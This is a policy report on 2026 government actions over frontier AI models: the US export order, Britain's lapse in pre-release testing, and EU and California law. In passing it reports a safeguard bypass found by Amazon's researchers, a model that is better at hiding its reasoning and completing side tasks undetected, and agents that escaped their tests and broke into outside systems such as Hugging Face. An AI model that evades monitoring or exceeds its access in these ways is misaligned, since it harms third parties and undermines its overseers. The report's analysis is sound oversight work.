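Officials were already uneasy about who could use these models. In April they opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to an earlier Mythos model (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). They later approved a list of 111 organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected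 of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the issue with White House officials and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Herrera and Nolan's sources said it came up during a call about something else, while a source in Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026) said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

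The next day, officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the models, an administration official told Axios. A source at the company said officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and described the problem only as a "national security threat". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued over three calls that the bypass was too narrow to matter much. According to Cai and Haslett, officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof".

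Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 that afternoon. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

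Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone worldwide. The administration apparently wanted this. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night and said the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

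### How the controls came off

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the list of organisations at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

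Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

Accounts differ on what the government's testers thought of Anthropic's safeguards. The US official told Axios that Anthropic came wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and got further fixes. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since a strong safeguard may still fall short of what an intelligence agency wants, but neither includes the test results. If the official is right, this is the first publicly known case in which government testers' findings kept a frontier model off the market, although the model had already been released.

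Lutnick attached conditions. In a letter that Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

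Anthropic published a longer list of its own:

- earlier government access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the testers
- prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- joint research teams and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research
- work with other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation

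Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. Anthropic also did not specify in its list how much earlier the testers would get models or how much computing power they would receive. But the promises to Lutnick differed from ordinary voluntary commitments because he had told Anthropic what might happen if it broke them.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

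The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which says the company now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to stop people from using an AI model.

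Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an awkward basis for a worldwide order, since the letter also applied to people with no connection to those services, in countries such as Canada.

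The main legal dispute is over what counts as an export. Sending Fable's weights to a customer in Paris would move the technology itself abroad, but a customer there who types a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. American rules also treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. So Commerce had to argue that letting someone use a model releases it.

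Earlier official positions count against that argument. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also notes that, for ordinary software, the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States cover source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

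Commerce has two possible replies. First, rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy, so access might eventually give away much of the technology. Second, some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the second argument seriously but points out that it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block such answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could be trusted.

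Lawyers disagreed about the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found it "plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan it was "very shaky". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving much less for a court to block.

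Even if the order was lawful, export law is a poor tool for controlling frontier risk. A developer that could verify its users' nationality could have kept selling the same model to Americans, including American criminals. The order also did not restrict how Anthropic's American staff used the models inside the company, where some of the worst loss-of-control risks might arise.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

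Officials gave several reasons for the order. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the bypass allowed "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic's new classifier could solve only the first of these problems, the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained about Anthropic's attitude and said the order would never have happened if the company had taken the warning seriously.

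Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws. It warned that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. It later reported that every other model it tried, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could match Fable's most worrying result in Amazon's report.

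Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outside experts largely agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

The government's best argument is that even if Amazon's bypass of Fable's safeguards exposed nothing important, a more serious one might have followed. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that officials feared this. Amazon had got past some of the safeguards within days, and Fable was built on a model that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. That risk would have been a decent reason for a short pause while testers looked harder,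 but it is a much weaker justification for a worldwide licence requirement with no end date.

### Government testers had already examined Fable

Before the launch, Anthropic's staff worked with the US government, the UK institute and private testers, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, nobody found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release date several times and that the government had not objected.

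If this is accurate, the early access did not help the government decide whether Fable was safe to release. Testers may have missed the kind of bypass that Amazon found, or seen similar ones and thought them tolerable. Either way, nobody had decided in advance how bad a jailbreak had to be to delay a launch. Anthropic could reasonably take silence as consent, and senior officials could just as reasonably say they had never approved anything. An objection in May would have postponed the launch, but by June Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

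After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. A shared scale would also be useful to governments, but Anthropic began drafting this one just after losing an argument about a jailbreak that, by its own account, would score low on the first criterion.

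Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required. The government had about a day to analyze Amazon's findings before Lutnick's letter.

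### GPT-5.6 and the lists of early users

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. On 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay was therefore at least 12 days.

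OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI judged the model to be below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework, but cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. Still, it objected to the government's process becoming "the long-term default". The delay is good evidence of the fourth level of power, since OpenAI postponed a general launch it wanted to make. Officials needed no formal order, probably because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

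On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was also deciding which organisations could get early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its two sources said the companies had previously made those choices themselves (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases and that any engagement with it is voluntary (Quartz, 2026).

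The denial does not fully answer the report, since officials could choose the early users without formally approving the release. They had clearly chosen users in at least one case, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June came with a list of who could use Mythos 5.

Some of Trump's allies disliked the new controls. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but by the end of June he was warning that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

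### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon made the export order harder to interpret. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the military from using its models and barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). No American company had received that label before.

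Courts have ruled differently on two versions of the designation. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

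The designation shows that the government can heavily penalise a frontier developer, but the government imposed it because Anthropic insisted on limits to how the military could use its models. That has little to do with enforcing safety, and could even discourage a company from setting such limits. Sacks denied that the designation was connected with the export order, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, encouraged the suspicion that it was by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

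### Cooperation under threat, or arbitrary power?

One interpretation is that voluntary cooperation works in the United States because the government has stronger powers in reserve. Kessler came close to saying so when a congressman asked how officials could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI's behaviour and Anthropic's new promises support his view.

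But these powers already existed when Anthropic rejected the request on 12 June. The company may not have realised that Commerce would use export law this way, since no government had done so before. The threat became effective only after officials carried it out. It may also have worked unusually well on Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and was poorly placed for a long fight over whether the government could switch off its best product.

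Critics see the episode as an arbitrary use of power where there should be a safety law. Lutnick acted through a private letter to one company, without a published standard or a stated reason, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI models. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that Biden's proposed AI rules had been "flawed and overly complex" but at least predictable. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepted that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. It worried more that a president with this power could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own.

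The evidence supports both views. American officials can make a frontier developer withdraw a model or delay a launch, a power that neither CAISI's agreements nor the British memoranda provide. But there is little sign that they used it in proportion to the danger. The clearest technical result was a filter against a technique that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Honest programmers now run into that filter more often.

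The order might lead a cautious developer to seek clear approval before its next launch, which would make government testing more useful. But it may also make companies slower to report weaknesses in their own or their partners' models. Amazon's cloud customers lost access to Fable a day after Amazon told the government about a flaw in the model.

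## Britain's loss of early access in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the UK institute test it first. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The Trump administration reportedly dropped the request in October. British officials had no legal right to the models, and nobody has disclosed what, if anything, they offered or threatened to get access back.

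### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Until then, the institute had regularly tested Anthropic's models. It had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and it tested Claude Opus 5's hacking abilities, according to that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without submitting it to the institute.

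Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 alongside Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have identical weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and hacking. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public but offered Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of US organisations". It said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

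Anthropic did not explain why it had left out the institute, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic". Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

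The restriction to American organisations does not fully explain the decision. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet the institute was able to test it. Another possible reason is an incident in July, when Mythos 5 agents acted against real people during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. That would have been a reasonable ground for making the institute wait, but Anthropic did not link the incident to its decision.

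British testers would have had plenty to examine. Anthropic rated the new model's hacking abilities the strongest of any model it had released. The model was also unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning revealed and at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor. Ticong reports that in one simulation it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. An outside tester could have checked whether that improvement held in other settings.

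Anthropic still used some outside testers, including METR, which examined how far the model could speed up AI research. But British officials did not learn from that work what the model might mean for British security.

### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the request to hold back new models had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico,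 and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The news was awkward for Burnham, who had met Trump and announced an AI partnership with the United States two days earlier.

The senior American official said that the White House wanted American systems secured before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software could reveal weaknesses in American networks to anyone who tests it, including an ally. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software and would have to wait while the Americans fixed their own systems. The heads of Britain's intelligence agencies had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists were using AI to attack sensitive infrastructure.

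The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", because the developers were American. That seems inconsistent with the treatment of other models. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, and IBTimes UK reported on 9 September that other companies were still giving the institute models before release. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

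The claim could still be true if the policy only required American agencies to go first and they had finished with Astra before the British began. The policy could also date from the unpublished framework that the White House completed in August.

Politico described the White House's move as a request, while *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called it an order. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic, because Lutnick could still reimpose the June export controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that those controls had shut out even cyber defenders from partner countries. Anthropic could therefore lose a great deal by refusing the White House, whereas turning down the UK institute broke no law.

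Anthropic still supported government oversight in general. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that in September Amodei was calling on governments to "pace the frontier". A company can sincerely want governments to test its models and still withhold a model from one government when a more powerful government asks it to.

### Which models Britain missed

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that Anthropic or OpenAI is clearly known to have released without a British test during the dispute.

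| Model | Release in 2026 | Evidence about a British test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No test before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | The institute tested it in the week of its release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Press reports suggest that Anthropic withheld it, but this is unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Press reports suggest that OpenAI withheld them, but this is unconfirmed |
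| Claude Mythos 5.2 | By 11 November | Anthropic's system card has a section on the institute's testing |

The timing makes it unclear whether the institute tested the three models of 22 September early, late or not at all. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats them as the subject of the White House request and counts Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. But the models were already on the market when Politico's report appeared, and neither company had answered Kelly's questions by publication.

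Once a model is public, the institute can test it as any customer could. With Fable 5.1, it could try to break the safeguards and look for flaws in source code, which Anthropic allows all users to do. But the safeguards block much of the riskier work in hacking and biology, so these tests would miss much of what the underlying model could do. Mythos 5.1 was difficult to test even after its launch, because Anthropic still did not offer British organisations direct access.

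Late tests can still improve a product, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent did. But Ticong notes that testing after launch is too late for the company to change its safeguards before anyone uses the model. The institute also does not get the early safeguards and internal security information that Anthropic shared with government testers in 2025.

The interruption affected new models, but the institute kept working on models it already had. It published its Astra findings four days after Politico's report and kept studying the July incident, which Anthropic had investigated separately, according to AISI (2026).

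### How access came back

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. According to Butcher, the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so either the request was broader than it first appeared or Google DeepMind's access had never stopped.

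The evidence for the reversal was thin at first. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in the Straits Times, relied on the Telegraph's account, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. By mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri treated the return of access as established and put the interruption at 17 days.

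The 17-day figure measures the time between two newspaper reports, and nobody has published the date of the original request. Forty days before the reversal, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, and the institute would normally have begun its work before the launch. So the interruption was considerably longer than 17 days for Anthropic's most powerful model.

Narayan's lobbying may have persuaded the White House, but Britain's public measures at the time would have been a weak threat. The day after the reversal, Narayan was due to warn in a speech that frontier developers could not regulate themselves, and to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The changes would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure, but would not require AI developers to submit models.

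The reversal may have had causes other than British lobbying. American agencies may have finished the reviews they wanted to do first. The administration was also becoming less hostile to safety measures in general. Two days before the reversal, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It is difficult to say how much the lobbying achieved without knowing what Narayan told the Americans.

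According to The Straits Times, the reversal meant that American developers could share models with Britain before release without getting into trouble with the administration. It does not guarantee Britain access, because developers can still refuse and the White House can still withdraw its permission.

The best sign that testing resumed is the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released by 11 November. Its alignment part includes a section on testing by the UK institute, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So within about a month of the reversal, the institute had tested the successor to the model it had missed. But testing one model from one company does not establish that access has been complete since. It is also unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

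### Would a British law have prevented this?

The episode shows that another government could cut off access that Britain had no legal right to. It is only weak evidence that Britain needed a law, because the developers and their models were in the United States, where American officials could act against them directly. A British law might have forced Anthropic to choose between a British penalty and another American export order, and the company would probably have obeyed its own government.

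A law would also have had to cover the right product. If it applied only to models offered in Britain, Anthropic could have pointed out that it did not offer Mythos 5.1 there. The law might have covered Fable 5.1, which has the same weights and was on general sale. But testing Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on would have revealed much less than testing Mythos 5.1, so the law would have had to require access to the model without safeguards. Anthropic could then have complied, delayed the British launch or left the British market.

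A legal duty could still have helped in other ways. Anthropic would have had to explain its decision to British officials, and the White House would have been asking a company to break an ally's law, a more serious step than asking it to skip a voluntary test. It is unclear whether that would have stopped anyone in September.

### What Britain can bargain with

Britain's most obvious asset is the institute's expertise, and developers who exclude the institute lose useful help. The institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, and Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. American testers also use Inspect, its evaluation software.

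The institute's expertise gives companies a reason to want its tests, but Britain can't easily use it to punish a company that refuses. Inspect is open source, so the institute can't take it away from American testers. Developers can also turn to CAISI or to non-profits such as METR. The institute's skills matter most when they add something American testers lack.

Classified cooperation may be worth more to the White House. British and American intelligence agencies have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. British officials can offer knowledge of attacks and attackers that no AI company has, which gives American officials a reason to include British testers. But Britain depends heavily on American intelligence, so a threat to withdraw the cooperation would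 be hard to believe, and there is no public sign that ministers made one.

Britain is also a decent market, with about 69 million people, more than twice as many as Australia. The government is a customer too, and Butcher reports that it plans to use frontier AI to defend its own departments against cyberattacks. This gives Britain bargaining power over companies, but the obstacle in September was the White House. If Britain had stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would have lost sales for following a request from its own government, and the British departments relying on the model for their defences would also have suffered.

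Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain a stronger position than most countries that want to test frontier models. British law applies to its staff and offices there, and many of its researchers would be difficult to move. But its parent company is American and could come under pressure from the White House. If Google DeepMind was among the companies whose access the Americans "reinstated" in October, its London headquarters was not enough to protect British testing.

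## What binding laws have obtained from the same companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can turn down a British request to test a model, but they have had legal duties in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. Under these laws, companies have written safety documents, answered officials' questions and, in at least one case, reported an incident. There is no public record of a fine, a delayed launch or a recalled model.

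### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10^25 operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, selects models by their cyber capability alone.

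Most of the detail is in a code of practice that the Commission released in July 2025. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in it on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to write a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model in the EU, to send a report on its risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They also promise to file a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

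Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while companies that refuse to sign must show it some other way, with less legal certainty.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. Meta refused to sign any of it, though it still has to obey the AI Act itself. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went far beyond the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

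The signatures of Mistral AI and xAI are the most informative because both companies had a poor record on voluntary promises. Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, and xAI weakened its own framework within weeks of signing the European chapter. The approaching law therefore probably explains why they signed. But signing shows only that they accepted a set of obligations, and the reports they owe the AI Office are confidential.

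### Powers without many testers

For the first year the duties applied but the AI Office could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary
- require the developer to reduce a risk
- ask the developer, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market
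- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, describes the Commission's power over the market as a power to "request". The word understates that power, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request. It can also fine a developer that refuses to let officials evaluate a model. The UK institute and CAISI have neither power.

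The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, which is large enough to affect whether it cooperates.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. They do not include licensing. A developer must assess its model before selling it in the EU but does not have to wait for officials to approve the result.

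The AI Office also has few people to use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pisonero Hernández reported in June that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in July that the EU would expand its capacity to evaluate models and aimed to have the new capacity working by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, but it can't replace a team that spends weeks attacking a model.

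The AI Office has the right to see frontier systems, but no public report shows it using its power to evaluate one. The UK institute has studied dozens without that right. If the AI Office did evaluate a model, an inexperienced team might miss a flaw that the British or American testers would have found, and the developer could then cite a clean official result.

Some European access has been voluntary too. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, before the new powers began. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Office has relied mainly on informal "compliance dialogues" with companies, and officials planned to continue them after August and use formal powers where talks fell short. Any concessions companies make in these dialogues leave no public record, so the Act may have had more influence than outsiders can see.

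### The Commission's questions about escaped agents

The first serious use of the powers concerns AI agents that left their test environments in 2026. One group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but officials judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Euronews' findings. Virkkunen said the Commission's first requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether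 the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests to both companies and was assessing their replies. Press reports in October had already called this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

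This gave officials modest leverage over information. The companies first chose what to send, officials decided it was not enough, and both companies then answered further questions. A refusal or a misleading answer could have led to a fine, whereas British officials who found a voluntary briefing inadequate could only ask again.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the Act is "product legislation" built around the moment when a product reaches the market. He thought experts still disagreed about how far the AI Office could use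 its powers before a model's release.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that a developer must manage a model's systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this argument, the breach is evidence that the developer managed its models badly, even if the test was exempt.

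The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, so it fits an accident poorly. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model under test was already on sale, because the exemption covers only the period before release. A court may eventually have to decide, and if the companies win, the Act would do little to regulate the internal work where loss of control might first appear.

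What a company has to report is also disputed. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). A cyberattack on a software company does not obviously fit this definition. The Commission says that cybersecurity breaches count, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

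OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly. In September independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. It had also not reported that its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

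Google was also slow to go public. One of its Gemini models got into three companies' systems during a test, and Google disclosed this nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. It may have told regulators privately. Even so, about a year after a reporting law took effect in the EU, the public still depended on journalists and outside researchers to learn about some of the incidents.

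### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its most demanding requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
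| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Official power to test a model | Yes | No | No |
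| Official power to restrict or recall a model | Yes, in the EU market | No | No |

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the model's release. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. This last duty covers more than a pre-release test would, since a company might use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

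*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law. California lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, but it requires them to disclose what they do and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. The state hopes to learn enough from this to write better rules later.

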